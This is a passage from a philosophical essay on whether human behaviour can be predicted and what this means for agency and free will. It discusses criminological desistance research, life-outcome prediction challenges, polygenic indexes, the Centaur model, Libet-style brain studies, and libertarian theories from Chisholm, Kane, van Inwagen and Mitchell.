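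Dépelteau objects that Archer treats structure and agency as things. He thinks that social life consists of people dealing with other people, and that structures are the patterns this produces. On his view, the tenant is dealing with a landlord who has other applicants, not with the housing market. He also suggests that theories like Archer's are popular because modern people want both individual freedom and a stable social order. That may be true, but it isn't evidence against the theories.

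His first objection is better, but it doesn't count against the internal conversation, since the tenant still has to think about what to say to the landlord. Stapleton comes closer to challenging it by arguing that social institutions actively produce the self-aware experience of choice, and that Archer is wrong to treat it as something people have independently of society. This seems plausible, since children probably learn to reason with themselves partly because adults reason with them. But an ability that comes from society can still belong to the person who has it, as speech does even though children learn it from adults.

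Casanova (2026), in *The agency-structure antinomy as social form*, complains that Archer leaves researchers to work out case by case how agents and structures are related, which is useful to them but solves no theoretical problem. But working case by case is hard to avoid for anyone who wants to know why one tenant moved out and another didn't.

### Giving up crime

Criminologists have argued about agency most directly in studies of desistance, or how offenders stop committing crimes. John Laub and Robert Sampson traced the later lives of 500 delinquent boys from Boston, whom Sheldon and Eleanor Glueck had begun to study around 1940. They followed the group's criminal records up to age 70 and interviewed 52 of the men. Marriage, steady work and military service often marked a turning point. In a 2006 analysis with Christopher Wimer, they estimated that a man's odds of committing a crime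 were about 35% lower when he was married than when he wasn't.

Yet men with similar jobs and marriages turned out differently. In *Shared Beginnings, Divergent Lives* (2003), Laub and Sampson used the term "situated choice" to mean that the men made real choices, but among the options their circumstances gave them. For example, a foreman can offer a former burglar a job, but the man still has to decide whether to turn up for work.

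"Situated choice" includes more than whatever marriage and work fail to predict, because some choice is already part of those predictors. A man chooses to propose and his partner chooses to accept, and both usually have reasons. A researcher who subtracts the effect of marriage and calls the rest agency has therefore excluded some of the man's most important decisions.

Robert Paternoster argued in 2017 that criminologists should make agency a central, organising concept. Under his definition, which Alex Piquero quotes, a person exercises agency when he deliberates and decides, forms an intention, carries it out, and keeps his actions in line with his purpose until he achieves it or changes his mind. This is much more than a label for ignorance. But a burglar who watches a house for a week, breaks in and sells the jewellery has done all of this, so agency in this sense cannot by itself explain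 why one man gives up burglary and another carries on.

Paternoster and Shawn Bushway had offered a better explanation in 2009. They proposed that an offender begins to see crime as the common cause of his failures, such as a lost job, a divorce and a prison sentence. He then becomes afraid of the person he will turn into if he continues. Researchers could ask prisoners about such fears before release and see whether those who have them are more likely to stop offending.

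In *Choosing Our Criminological Future*, Francis Cullen (2017) accepts that agency may inspire creative research, but opposes making it the organising concept of criminology. He argues that criminologists must study causes if they want to be scientific, understand how people develop from childhood on, and design programmes that help offenders. He also fears that talk of agency would support harsh punishment. He proposes instead a "cognitive criminology", which would study how offenders think and how they see crime.

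The fear about punishment is a reason for criminologists to choose their words carefully, but it is irrelevant to why people stop offending. Cullen's point about causes is stronger, because if the inquiry ends at "he decided to go straight", nobody learns what helped him decide or can offer the same help to the next prisoner. Still, Cullen's cognitive criminology would have to study the regrets and fears that Paternoster and Bushway wrote about, so the two sides disagree less than their slogans imply.

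Piquero suspects that agency matters more for some crimes, such as terrorist attacks that take long planning, than for others. He agrees with Cullen that this is an empirical question, but it will be hard to answer while researchers mean different things by "agency". Healy (2013), in *Changing Fate?*, found that researchers used so many definitions and measures of agency that its role in desistance remained unclear.

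### Measuring agency in advance

Researchers can avoid invoking agency only after the event by measuring part of it early and checking whether it predicts later behaviour. Terrie Moffitt and colleagues did this for self-control in *A Gradient of Childhood Self-Control Predicts Health, Wealth, and Public Safety* (2011). They followed about a thousand people born in Dunedin, New Zealand, in 1972 and 1973. Parents, teachers and researchers had rated them between ages 3 and 11 on traits such as persistence, attention and impulsiveness. By age 32, 43% of the fifth with the least self-control had a criminal conviction, compared with 13% of the fifth with the most. Self-control still predicted convictions after the researchers accounted for intelligence and social class.

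That is a large difference between groups, but a weak guide to any one child, since 57% of the children in the lowest fifth for self-control had no conviction. The ratings also covered impulsive aggression, which is rather close to the behaviour they predicted. Because the study was observational, something else might have caused both the low scores and the crimes.

Experiments on intentions partly address this last problem, although they concern behaviour in general and not crime. *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) combined 47 tests in which researchers randomly assigned people to a treatment that strengthened their intention to do something. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations compared with the control group, and behaviour then changed by 0.36 standard deviations. So intentions appear to affect behaviour, though people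 often fail to carry them out. Some treatments may also have changed behaviour in other ways, such as by teaching people a skill, in which case 0.36 overstates the effect of intentions.

Agency, in the sense of acting on purpose and for reasons, has to be one of the causes of behaviour in order to explain it. A prisoner who resolves to stop stealing, and stops because of that resolution, has exercised agency even if a researcher recorded the resolution in advance and predicted the result. A sceptic might say that once a psychologist has put intentions into an equation beside income and schooling, they are just one more cause and the agent has vanished. The sceptic is right that no questionnaire can measure agency if it means a power outside all causes, but then Loyal and Barnes's objection applies and such a power can't explain anything in sociology either.

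Self-control is a more doubtful example of agency than intention, because it is an ability, and measuring it doesn't show what a person uses it for. A patient fraudster may need a great deal of self-control. A criminologist trying to find out whether he is likely to stop offending would also have to ask him what he wants.

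## How much human behaviour can now be predicted, and does prediction remove agency?

The shrinking argument depends on researchers getting steadily better at predicting what people do. If they are, it is reasonable to ask how much will be left for free will to explain. Several large projects have now measured how well researchers can predict people's lives, and most found that the predictions were poor.

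### Teenagers and births

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known test, the Fragile Families Challenge. It used data on 4,242 American families with a child born around 2000, with 12,942 variables per family collected between the child's birth and the age of nine. The organisers asked researchers to predict six outcomes for the family when the child was fifteen, including the child's school grades, whether the family had faced eviction and whether the main carer had lost a job. They gave teams the outcomes for half of the families to train their models on, and kept the other half to score the predictions. In all, 160 teams made valid entries.

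The organisers scored each entry by R², the share of the variance in the held-back families' outcomes that its predictions explained. Perfect predictions score 1, and predictions no better than guessing the average every time score 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means that the squared errors were a fifth smaller than those from guessing the average, but the typical error was only about a tenth smaller, since √0.8 is roughly 0.89.

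A simple model with four variables did almost as well as the winners. Three of the variables described the mother at the child's birth, and the fourth was an earlier measure of the outcome or of something close to it. The teams used many different methods, yet even the two entries that disagreed most were closer to each other than the best entry was to the actual outcomes. This makes it hard to blame the poor results on any one team's choice of method.

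The six outcomes might have been unusually hard to predict. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, tried 484 outcomes from the same study and trained up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. A few outcomes were much easier to predict, such as the teenager's height (0.62) and the household's income (0.53). But a model given only a child's sex and height at nine predicted height at fifteen about as well as the full procedure did. Across all the outcomes, the full procedure's median advantage over a single-variable model was 0.01.

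We can't tell from this result whether the gap has narrowed since 2020, because Cantrell and colleagues deliberately used methods like those of the Challenge teams. Newer methods or better data may improve the predictions.

Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register*, had both. They asked 147 researchers to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some teams also worked with official registers covering about six million people, and two of them used the kind of model that lies behind modern chatbots. The score this time was F1, which combines precision (p), the share of the people picked out by the model who did have a child, with recall (r), the share of the people who had a child whom the model picked out:

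F1 = 2pr/(p + r).

The best survey-based model had a precision of 91% and a recall of 66%, for an F1 of 0.76. The best register-based model had an F1 of only 0.59, and the chatbot-style models did slightly worse than an older method. Births were more common in the survey sample, which inflates the survey model's score, but that model was also more accurate when both made predictions about the same people.

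The survey's main advantage was that it asked people whether and when they intended to have a child. A model that used only these answers scored 0.64, and most of the teams' entries failed to beat it. When the organisers removed the answers from two of the strongest models, both did much worse. So asking people about their plans is one of the best ways to predict whether they will have a baby. This is a problem for the view that a successful prediction leaves out people's agency.

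### Three sources of the residual

For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 73 people from 40 of the families to find out why the grades in the Challenge had been so hard to predict. They deliberately included many children whose grades were far better or far worse than the winning model had predicted.

They divide the average squared error into two parts. Let X be everything the researchers knew about a child, Y the child's grades and f(X) the prediction. Then, writing E for an average,

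E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E(Y | X))²].

Suppose two children look the same in the data, but one goes on to average 2 and the other 4. A model that predicts 3.5 for both makes squared errors of 2.25 and 0.25, which average 1.25. A better model would predict 3, the true average for such children, and its squared errors would average 1. The extra 0.25 in the first model's error is what Lundberg and colleagues call learning error, the last term in the formula. The remaining 1 comes from the difference between the two children, and no model can remove it without more information about them.

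Lundberg and colleagues call this remainder "irreducible error", by which they mean only that even a perfect model could not reduce it with the same data. It can have three different sources.

One source of prediction error is causes that are missing from the data. Bella (a pseudonym) had a happy childhood, but after the age of nine her father died, her mother became depressed and her grades collapsed. Charles, who attended school online, spent one term in the basement playing video games instead of working. His grade average that term was 1.75, while the model had predicted 3.15. Lola did better than expected, perhaps because an elderly neighbour, whom no survey question had covered, got her ready for school each morning while her mother was in trouble.

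Measurement error is another source of prediction error. At nine, Hennessey had to say how close she felt to her mother, and the lowest of the four options was "not very close". The two fought physically, and her mother sometimes threw her out or called the police. The model could not distinguish her from children who merely got on badly with their mothers, and it predicted an average of 2.71 when she got 1.25. Random errors tend to cancel out when researchers combine several questions into one score, and Cantrell and colleagues found that such scores were easier to predict than other outcomes, with a median R² of 0.06 against 0.02.

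The third source is irreducible chance, if it exists. An event happens by chance in this sense if nothing before it determined that it would happen. Interviews could not have identified such an event, because an event with no determining cause looks the same as one whose cause hasn't been discovered. Yan and Rahal (2024) conclude in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* that researchers can't know how close they are to the limit. To know, they would have to be sure they had measured everything relevant perfectly and found the correct model.

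This conclusion leaves open how far better data will raise today's low scores, so neither people who accept the shrinking argument nor believers in free will can assume the answer that favours their view.

Sivak and colleagues tried to quantify the role of chance. They simulated a population in which only age, partnership, intentions and luck affected births. Luck determined how quickly a couple conceived, whether the pregnancy lasted and whether contraception failed. For a sample like the survey's, a model given everything except the luck scored 0.94 if contraceptive failure caused 1% of births, and 0.86 if it caused 17%. The real models scored below both figures, so luck of this kind accounts for only part of their errors. Sivak and colleagues also acknowledge that biologists may one day be able to measure the causes of some of what they counted as luck. The simulation therefore estimates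 how well anyone could predict births with present knowledge, and can't show that births are undetermined.

As in twin studies, people's choices appear in both the explained and the unexplained parts. Charles's decision to play games instead of working was part of the residual, but so was the death of Bella's father. A Dutch couple's decision to have a baby, which they had reported in the survey, was part of what was explained.

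### Prediction from DNA

The gap has narrowed most clearly in genetics. A polygenic index predicts a trait by adding up the tiny statistical effects of many genetic variants. *Polygenic prediction of educational attainment within and between families from genome-wide association* (Okbay, Wu and Wang, 2022) compares indexes from successive studies of how long people stay in education. The earliest index, based on about 127,000 people, explained 2.6% of the variance, while the latest, based on three million, explained 13.3%.

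The index can separate groups quite well. In one American sample, 71% of people in the top tenth had a college degree, compared with 7% in the bottom tenth. But people with the same index differed so much that, according to Okbay and colleagues, it can't meaningfully predict an individual's education. They also see diminishing returns from ever larger samples.

Much of this predictive power doesn't come from the child's own genes acting on the child. Parents who pass on variants linked to long schooling tend to have more schooling themselves, and they may provide a different sort of home. Okbay and colleagues removed such influences by controlling for the parents' indexes, which cut the effect of the child's index to 0.556 of its former size. Variance explained depends on the square of the effect, so about 31% of the index's predictive power was left, compared with 83% for height. In *What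 do polygenic scores really predict?*, Lin (2026) reports a similar pattern among twins, where about half of the prediction for cognitive and educational outcomes reflected differences between families. Lin thinks researchers may reasonably use both parts to predict a trait, but should separate them to explain how it develops.

The accuracy of an index also depends on the society people grow up in. *Raising the Floor?* reports that in Swedish twin data, the link between the index and education more than doubled between people born in the 1920s and those born in the 1980s. In *Genetic associations with education have increased and are patterned by socioeconomic context*, prediction also improved across three groups born in 1946, 1958 and 1970, while the share with a university degree rose from 9% to 31%. Better indexes can't explain these increases, because the researchers compared generations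 rather than older and newer indexes. Plausibly, more of the people who were inclined to study could afford to. If so, the later generations became more predictable because they had more freedom to do what they wanted.

### Ten million choices in the laboratory

Behaviour ought to be easier to predict in laboratory experiments, because everyone faces the same few options and the researcher can see what each person has just done. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Marcel Binz and colleagues (2025) built a model called Centaur by further training a large language model on more than ten million choices made by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. In nearly every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than the specialised models psychologists had built for the task. The geometric mean of the probability it gave to the option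 a person actually chose was about 64%, compared with 57% for the specialised models. That is a clear improvement, but it still leaves a good deal of uncertainty, because many of the tasks offered only two options.

Binz and colleagues presented Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of the mind, but other psychologists objected. *Centaur: A model without a theory* (Bowers et al., 2025) reported that Centaur could recall 256 digits in a memory test in which people manage about seven. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some tasks with an order to give the same answer every time. Centaur still tended towards the answers people had given under the original instructions. This suggests that it had learned patterns in the sequences of answers and did not need to understand what the participants were trying to do.

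The critics' point matters here because the shrinking argument is about explanation. Suppose Centaur correctly predicts that a gambler will switch to the other slot machine on her next turn. We still don't know why she switched. She may have been bored, or believed that the first machine had run out of luck. "Centaur predicted it" explains her switch no better than "she chose to", which explains very little.

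### Brain activity before a decision

Brain research seems to offer a more threatening kind of prediction, of what someone will do before she knows it herself. In 1983, the American neuroscientist Benjamin Libet and his colleagues asked people to flex a wrist or finger whenever they felt like it, while watching a spot move round a clock face. Afterwards, people reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity before a voluntary movement. On average, it began about 550 milliseconds before the movement, and people dated the urge to about 200 milliseconds before it. Libet concluded that the brain begins to prepare an act before the person is aware of wanting to act, though he thought she could still veto it.

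In *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (2008), Chun Siong Soon and colleagues scanned people's brains while they chose whether to press a button with their left or right hand. A computer could use activity in the frontal cortex to predict the choice up to ten seconds before people felt they had decided, but it was right only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Martin Lages and Katarzyna Jaworska showed in 2012 that a computer could do about as well in this kind of task using only people's previous button presses.

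Recordings from inside the skull give better predictions over shorter periods. Itzhak Fried and colleagues (2011) recorded from single neurons in epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains for treatment. They could use 256 neurons to predict a movement with more than 80% accuracy, 700 milliseconds before the patients reported deciding to move.

So something in the brain does come before the reported decision. What that activity amounts to is much less clear. Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene (2012) proposed that the early part of the readiness potential is mostly noise. In their model, activity x drifts up and down, and the person moves when it happens to cross a threshold. In each small step of time Δt, it changes by

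Δx = (I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt.

The term I is a weak, steady push towards moving, which comes from having agreed to move at some point. The term kx is a leak that pulls high activity back down, and ξ is a random number scaled by c.

Researchers usually align many recordings at the moment of movement and average the activity before it. In this model, every movement follows a crossing of the threshold, so the average is bound to rise beforehand. Averaging a river's level over the days before each of its floods would likewise show a steady rise, even if on most of those days the river could just as easily have fallen. The start of the readiness potential therefore may not show that the brain had already settled on moving.

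Schurger and his colleagues tested the idea by interrupting people with clicks at random moments and telling them to press a button as fast as they could after each one. If activity drifts, it will sometimes be near the threshold when the click comes, and those responses should be quick. As they expected, a slow build-up like the readiness potential preceded the quickest responses, although nobody could have been preparing for an unpredictable click.

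Later reviews have weakened Libet's case further. *A meta-analysis of Libet-style experiments*, by Moritz Braun, Janet Wessler and Malte Friese (2021), found much the same overall pattern of timing as Libet had described. But only six studies had measured the most important interval, between the start of the brain activity and the conscious intention, and the estimate of its length was very uncertain. The same year, Schurger and other colleagues, in *What Is the Readiness Potential?*, called for a reassessment of what the readiness potential can show about free will.

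Schurger's model doesn't prove that people have free will either. If random fluctuations determine when a finger moves, the person doesn't seem to have any more control than if an unconscious plan determines it.

These experiments leave out most of what agency involves, because participants had to move for no particular reason. Uri Maoz and colleagues (2019) compared such arbitrary choices with ones that mattered. In some rounds, people chose which of two charities would receive $1,000. In others, both charities would get the same amount whichever button people pressed. The usual readiness potential appeared before the arbitrary choices but was largely absent before the ones with consequences. This is only one experiment, but it is a good reason not to draw conclusions about consequential decisions, such as whether to marry or commit a burglary, from studies of arbitrary wrist movements.

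### Predictable people and unpredictable storms

Even if researchers overcame all these difficulties and could predict almost everything people do, it would not follow that people had no agency. Suppose a builder offers a planning officer £5,000 to approve an extension. Colleagues who have known her for twenty years are certain that she will refuse, and she does. They can predict this because they know what she cares about. She would have accepted the money if it had been a fee the builder owed the council, and they could have predicted that too. Her refusal is a very clear case of acting for a reason.

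A tornado's path, on the other hand, can be unpredictable even to the best forecasters, but nobody thinks the tornado chooses it. Unpredictability is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for agency.

Yet there is some support for the suspicion that people often see agency just where their predictions fail. Adam Waytz and colleagues (2010), in *Making sense by making sentient*, found that people whose computers malfunctioned more often were more inclined to say that the machines had minds of their own. People also attributed more of a mind to gadgets that were described as unpredictable. If the uncle says his nephew "chose to" steal only because he can't think why he did it, the uncle may be making a similar mistake.

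Unpredictability can't be the only thing that leads people to see a mind in something, since hardly anyone sees one in a tossed coin. Predictability doesn't always make a person look like a machine, either. A beginner at chess who falls into the same trap in every game seems to be playing mechanically. A strong player who reliably takes back a queen is just as predictable but doesn't. The beginner keeps making the same move when she has good reason to make another, while the strong player would leave the queen alone if taking it lost the game.

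Prediction bears on determinism less directly than people often suppose. If someone could predict every human choice without error from facts about the distant past, that would be strong evidence that earlier events fix what people do, and so strong evidence against libertarianism about free will. Failing to predict choices is much weaker evidence against determinism, because even a fully determined system can be unpredictable in practice when tiny measurement errors grow quickly. Good predictions about groups show very little either way, since a casino can forecast its yearly takings closely even if each spin of the wheel is pure chance.

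We can tell whether a prediction threatens someone's agency by asking what would make it fail. Suppose a psychologist predicts that a thief will empty the till because he is in debt and expects nobody to notice. She would withdraw the prediction if a friend lent him the money or the owner put up a camera, so the prediction depends on his reasons. Suppose instead that a neurologist predicts the theft from a brain scan, and that people with similar scans keep stealing even when their debts are paid, a camera is running and the owner is standing beside them. That would be good evidence that their reasons made no difference.

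Neither the family surveys nor the button-pressing experiments found anything like this, though neither tested for it. The Dutch study is mild evidence for the opposite, since its forecasts were less accurate when they left out people's intentions. That is only a correlation, but when researchers strengthened people's intentions in the experiments that Webb and Sheeran combined, people's behaviour changed as well.

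## Do theories of undetermined free choice depend on a gap in the causes?

Compatibilists can welcome any cause of behaviour that scientists discover. Libertarians have more at stake, because they think free will requires some choices that nothing earlier settled. They therefore need a gap in the sense of an event that nothing determines, which is different from a cause that nobody knows. C. D. Broad drew this distinction in *Determinism, Indeterminism, and Libertarianism* (1934), pointing out that whether an event is determined doesn't depend on what anyone knows or believes about it.

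Libertarians also tend to reason in the opposite direction from the believers whom Drummond criticised, who found no cause and inferred God. Libertarians usually start from responsibility and infer that something must be undetermined. In *Human Freedom and the Self*, Roderick Chisholm (1964) discusses a man who shoots another. Some compatibilists take "he could have done otherwise" to mean "he would have if he had chosen to". Chisholm objects that the second statement could be true of a man who was unable to choose otherwise, and who therefore could not have refrained from shooting. Broad makes a similar point about a morphine addict. At every stage of the addiction, the man would avoid the drug if he willed it strongly enough. By the end he cannot will it that strongly, and we stop saying that he ought to resist.

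Compatibilists can reply that addiction damages an ability which ordinary causes leave intact. But whoever is right, libertarians are not just using "free will" as a name for their failure to find a cause. It is harder to say what they put in the gap. Broad thought that the gap alone was useless to them. If a man's desire to steal just happened to be stronger than his desire to be honest, and could equally have been weaker, then his theft is "in the strictest sense, an accident". An effort to strengthen one of the desires doesn't help if that effort was undetermined too.

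### A person as a cause

One proposal is that the person causes the choice. Suppose Sarah raises her hand to ask a question. On the standard theory of action, her desire and belief caused the movement. According to agent-causal theories, Sarah caused it, and her causing it does not consist in any event inside her. Goff points out in *Panpsychism and Free Will* that on the libertarian version, the movement has a cause but Sarah's causing it does not.

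Chisholm borrows an example from Aristotle, in which a staff moves a stone, a hand moves the staff and a man moves the hand. Physiologists would add muscles and brain events between the man and his hand. Chisholm holds that at least one of these events, presumably in the brain, is caused by the man and not by another event. He concludes that each of us, when we act, is "a prime mover unmoved" and so has a power that some people would attribute only to God.

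Chisholm considers the objection that his view doesn't explain how a brain event that a man causes differs from one that just happens. The difference can't be some further event in the man, because then that event would be the cause. Chisholm answers that the man caused one event and not the other. He admits that this may not satisfy everyone, but says that ordinary causation is no clearer, since it is just as hard to say what "B caused A" adds to "B happened and then A happened".

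The two cases are less alike than he suggests. Someone who says that a burst tyre caused a crash can add that the car would have stayed upright if the tyre had held. There is no comparable test for the thief in the shop. We could ask what would have happened if his debts, beliefs or mood had been different, but Chisholm says those did not cause the theft. If the thief had not existed, there would have been no theft, but he would not have had hiccups either, and nobody thinks he caused his hiccups as an unmoved mover.

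Broad also argued that a cause could not make something happen at a particular time unless some part of the cause had a date. Suppose the thief has been standing in the shop since four and empties the till at ten past. If the cause was simply the man, why did the theft begin at ten past and not at four? The natural answer is that he noticed the owner go into the stockroom, but noticing is an event. Similarly, when people say that a stone broke a window, they mean that the stone's hitting the window broke it. Broad concluded that agent causation was impossible.

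Some agent-causal theorists avoid this problem by holding that events also help cause the choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* describes a version by Randolph Clarke in which the person and his reasons both cause the choice, but the reasons do not determine it. Noticing the empty shop could then explain why the thief chose at ten past four, and his debt could explain what attracted him. But the person then contributes only the causing of one choice rather than the other, and the theory does not explain how he does that.

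Timothy O'Connor, the best-known recent defender of agent causation, thinks that in a free decision the person causes his own intention, and that his reasons need not cause anything. A thief's debt can explain his theft because he had wanted to pay it off and the intention he formed was to take the money for that purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a desire that did nothing to bring about a decision would not seem to explain it. Similarly, if lightning starts a fire in dry brush, the dryness explains why the lightning did so only because it helped to cause the fire. Murray, in *O'Connor's argument for indeterminism*, adds that O'Connor merely stipulates that free acts are undetermined.

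O'Connor and several others also argue that all causation is fundamentally causation by things, as when water dissolves a lump of sugar. People would then be no exception in nature. But an electron might then be an undetermined source of what it does, so being such a source could not be enough to make anyone free. Goff explores the idea that agent causation exists even among particles, though he argues only that this is plausible if one already takes agent causation and consciousness as basic facts.

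In 1962 the Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson, who based responsibility on attitudes such as resentment and gratitude, complained of the "panicky metaphysics" of libertarianism. He thought that libertarians feared determinism would make blame senseless and had invented an obscure power to prevent this. Chisholm comes fairly close to doing so. He argues that a responsible act can't be caused by other events and can't be uncaused, so the agent must cause it. This argument by elimination may be sound, but it describes the power only by what it is not. So far, "agent causation" is a placeholder, and nobody has used it to find out much about how people choose.

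Immanuel Kant's theory shows that agent causation need not involve a gap in nature. In an essay for a special issue of the philosophy journal Argumenta (2025), Derk Pereboom reads Kant as holding that people are free agent-causes even though strict causal laws govern the whole natural world. Brain science could not shrink that kind of freedom, but Kant accepted that no discovery could support it either. He thought we have to believe in it for practical reasons, because we could not otherwise make sense of moral deliberation.

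### Kane's divided will

Robert Kane tried to explain undetermined choice using only desires, reasons and efforts. His theory allows some free acts to be determined. The planning officer who refused the builder's bribe may have been too honest to take it and still deserve credit, if she helped to make herself honest through earlier undetermined choices. Kane calls these earlier choices self-forming actions.

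Kane thinks that undetermined free choices happen when people are torn. Suppose the thief at the till wants the money but also believes it would be wrong to steal from someone who trusts him. Kane thinks that he then makes an effort to resist temptation, and that the strength of this effort is indeterminate, much as the position or momentum of a tiny particle can be. The choice that follows is therefore undetermined. In later work, Kane says that the person makes two efforts at once, one towards each choice. Whichever choice he makes, he has succeeded in doing something he was trying to do, for reasons he had.

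Kane compares this to a man who hits a glass tabletop to break it. Even if it was undetermined whether the glass would break, the man can be responsible for breaking it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that we blame him because we assume he was free when he swung his arm. The thief's two efforts must likewise be free if they are to make his choice free. Kane traces their freedom to the character the thief formed through earlier choices. But those choices came from efforts too, and eventually we reach a small child whose first efforts came before any free choice.

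Kane and Alfred Mele answer that responsibility can start very small. Mele gives the example of a boy who decides not to snatch his sister's toy. It seems harsh to say that he deserves no credit merely because he might have snatched it. Most parents would agree, but they would praise him just as much if his good upbringing had determined his decision. The example therefore doesn't show that he deserves any more credit for the decision being undetermined.

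It also seems odd to try to make two choices that one knows to be incompatible. Still, Kane does more than name what is unexplained. He says which choices are undetermined and what happens in a person who makes them, and parts of this could turn out to be false. The main doubt about his theory is whether anyone can control an undetermined outcome.

### Rewinding the world a thousand times

Peter van Inwagen believes in free will and thinks it is incompatible with determinism, yet he gave one of the best-known arguments that undetermined choices are mere chance. He imagines a woman, Alice, who has to decide whether to lie.

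1. Nothing before Alice's decision settles whether she will lie or tell the truth.
2. God returns the world to the moment before her decision, again and again, and lets it run on each time.
3. Alice lies in some replays and tells the truth in others, and as the replays add up, the proportion of lies settles down.
4. Anyone watching would become convinced that what she does in the next replay is a matter of chance.
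5. Her original decision was no different from a replay, so it was a matter of chance as well.
6. If it was a matter of chance, it was not up to her.

Peped's *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism* quotes his figures. After the first 101 runs, Alice has told the truth 53 times and lied 48 times. After 1,001 runs, the totals are 493 and 508. This is just how a fair coin behaves. If an outcome has probability p on each of n independent tries, its observed share will typically differ from p by about

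√(p(1 − p)/n).

If p is one half, the standard deviation of the share of truths is 5 percentage points after 101 tries and 1.6 points after 1,001. Alice's share differs from one half by 2.5 points after 101 tries and by 0.7 points after 1,001.

Van Inwagen thinks that agent causation would not help Alice. She would cause herself to lie in some replays and to tell the truth in others, and her choice would still look like chance to the spectators. He concludes that free will exists but is a mystery.

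One reply is to deny that the proportion must settle. In *Degrees of freedom*, Thyssen and Wenmackers (2020) think that fixed probabilities would threaten free will in much the same way as determinism, and they look for kinds of openness that don't involve such probabilities. For example, without a certain extra condition, Newton's laws allow a ball at rest on top of a specially shaped dome to start sliding at any time and in any direction, and they assign no probabilities to these outcomes. But a ball that slides off for no reason has no control over its motion, and Alice would hardly have more control over whether she lies if her share of lies never settled.

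Pruss (2022) argues similarly against van Inwagen. He claims that the other patterns the replays might show would be either neutral about Alice's control or evidence against it. By the rule behind Caplan's argument about twins, a settled proportion therefore can't also be evidence against her control. Pruss's argument shows that the thousand replays add little, but it doesn't show that Alice has control, since she might lack it whatever pattern appeared.

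Showing that Alice's choice is a matter of chance also doesn't show that it isn't up to her. A basketball player who makes 80% of her free throws would score about 800 times in a thousand replays, and each basket would still be to her credit. But she is trying to score every time, so a miss is not something she meant to do. Alice is supposed to be in control whether she lies or tells the truth. Kane therefore needs his two efforts, which would make both outcomes something she was trying to achieve.

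William James compared a brain with undetermined processes to dice that someone keeps throwing and, in a passage that Thyssen and Wenmackers quote, asked whether consciousness could load them. Reasons might load the dice. If Alice learned that lying would save a friend's life, she might lie in nine tenths of the replays instead of half, and this change would reflect what she cares about. Her reasons still would not explain why she lied in replay 600 and told the truth in replay 601.

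In *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, Shabo argues that libertarians can't plausibly distinguish undetermined actions from openly randomised outcomes. Suppose a surgeon puts a device in Alice's head that measures the strength of her reasons, sets the odds accordingly and picks an outcome at random. Nobody would call the result her free choice. A libertarian can reply that the device interferes with her deliberation, whereas natural randomness in her own neurons would be part of it. That difference is real, but it is hard to see why randomness in her own neurons should give her more control.

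### Why this choice and not the other?

The same difficulty arises without rewinding. If the thief's choice was undetermined up to the last moment, there is a possible world that is exactly like ours until that moment but in which he leaves the money alone. Nothing about him beforehand accounts for the difference, so it seems to be luck, and it is hard to see how he could deserve blame for bad luck.

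Libertarians can answer that a reason may explain what someone did without explaining why he didn't do something else. This is true of causes in general. Smoking explains why a woman got lung cancer, even though most smokers never get it. It doesn't explain why she got it when her husband, who smoked as much, did not. Similarly, the thief's debt can explain why he took the money, even if he might have resisted.

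According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christopher Franklin thinks that libertarians can also explain why the thief stole rather than walking away. On his account, the thief's desire for money raised the probability of stealing and caused the theft. If he had walked away, his desire to act rightly would have explained that instead. But the thief has both desires whether he steals or walks away, so they can't explain why he does one rather than the other, just as a shared family income couldn't explain why only one of two brothers stole.

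So a libertarian should concede that when a choice is undetermined until the moment it is made, nothing explains why the person made it rather than the alternative. This is awkward for anyone who hoped free will would explain that contrast. If libertarians are right about the thief, there is no such explanation for scientists to find, so "he chose to" isn't a placeholder for one.

The thief may still have had control. He acted on purpose, for a reason he understood, and he would have acted differently if the reason had been weaker. But all of this would also be true if his reasons had determined the theft. Kane and others say that the undetermined thief has something extra, because he could have exercised his control in either of two ways. This gives him another option, but it does not seem to give him any more influence over which option he takes.

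### Mitchell's noisy brain

In *Free Agents* (2023), Kevin Mitchell gives a biological argument that choices are open. He argues that the components of the nervous system are noisy, so low-level physics does not fix what an animal will do, and that animals evolved ways of deciding what to do for their own reasons. Mitchell defends this view in *Undetermined* (2025) against Sapolsky, who accepts that physics is not deterministic at the quantum level but thinks that a person has only one possible response to any situation. Mitchell replies that Sapolsky has shown only that genes, hormones and childhood influence behaviour, which nobody disputes.

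Mitchell compares a person to a judge. Judges can't calculate the right sentence for every crime from laws and past cases, so they have to weigh the facts of each case. Likewise, a brain can't store in advance how much every consideration should count in every situation, because there are too many possible situations. For example, a woman who is offered a job abroad while her father is ill has to work out how much the job, the money and her father matter to her now. In Mitchell's view, working this out is how she decides, not something that happens to her while she waits for the answer.

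This is a good description of a hard decision, but it doesn't show that the decision was open. A pocket calculator has no stored answer to most sums. It works each one out on the spot, yet the same sum produces the same answer every time. Mitchell would say that brains differ because their parts are noisy, and he claims that thinking could be deterministic only if the neural processes beneath it were. That claim is too strong, because the pressure in a tyre stays steady even though the air molecules inside move haphazardly. Mitchell himself allows for something similar when he says that higher-level constraints could fix behaviour despite the noise.

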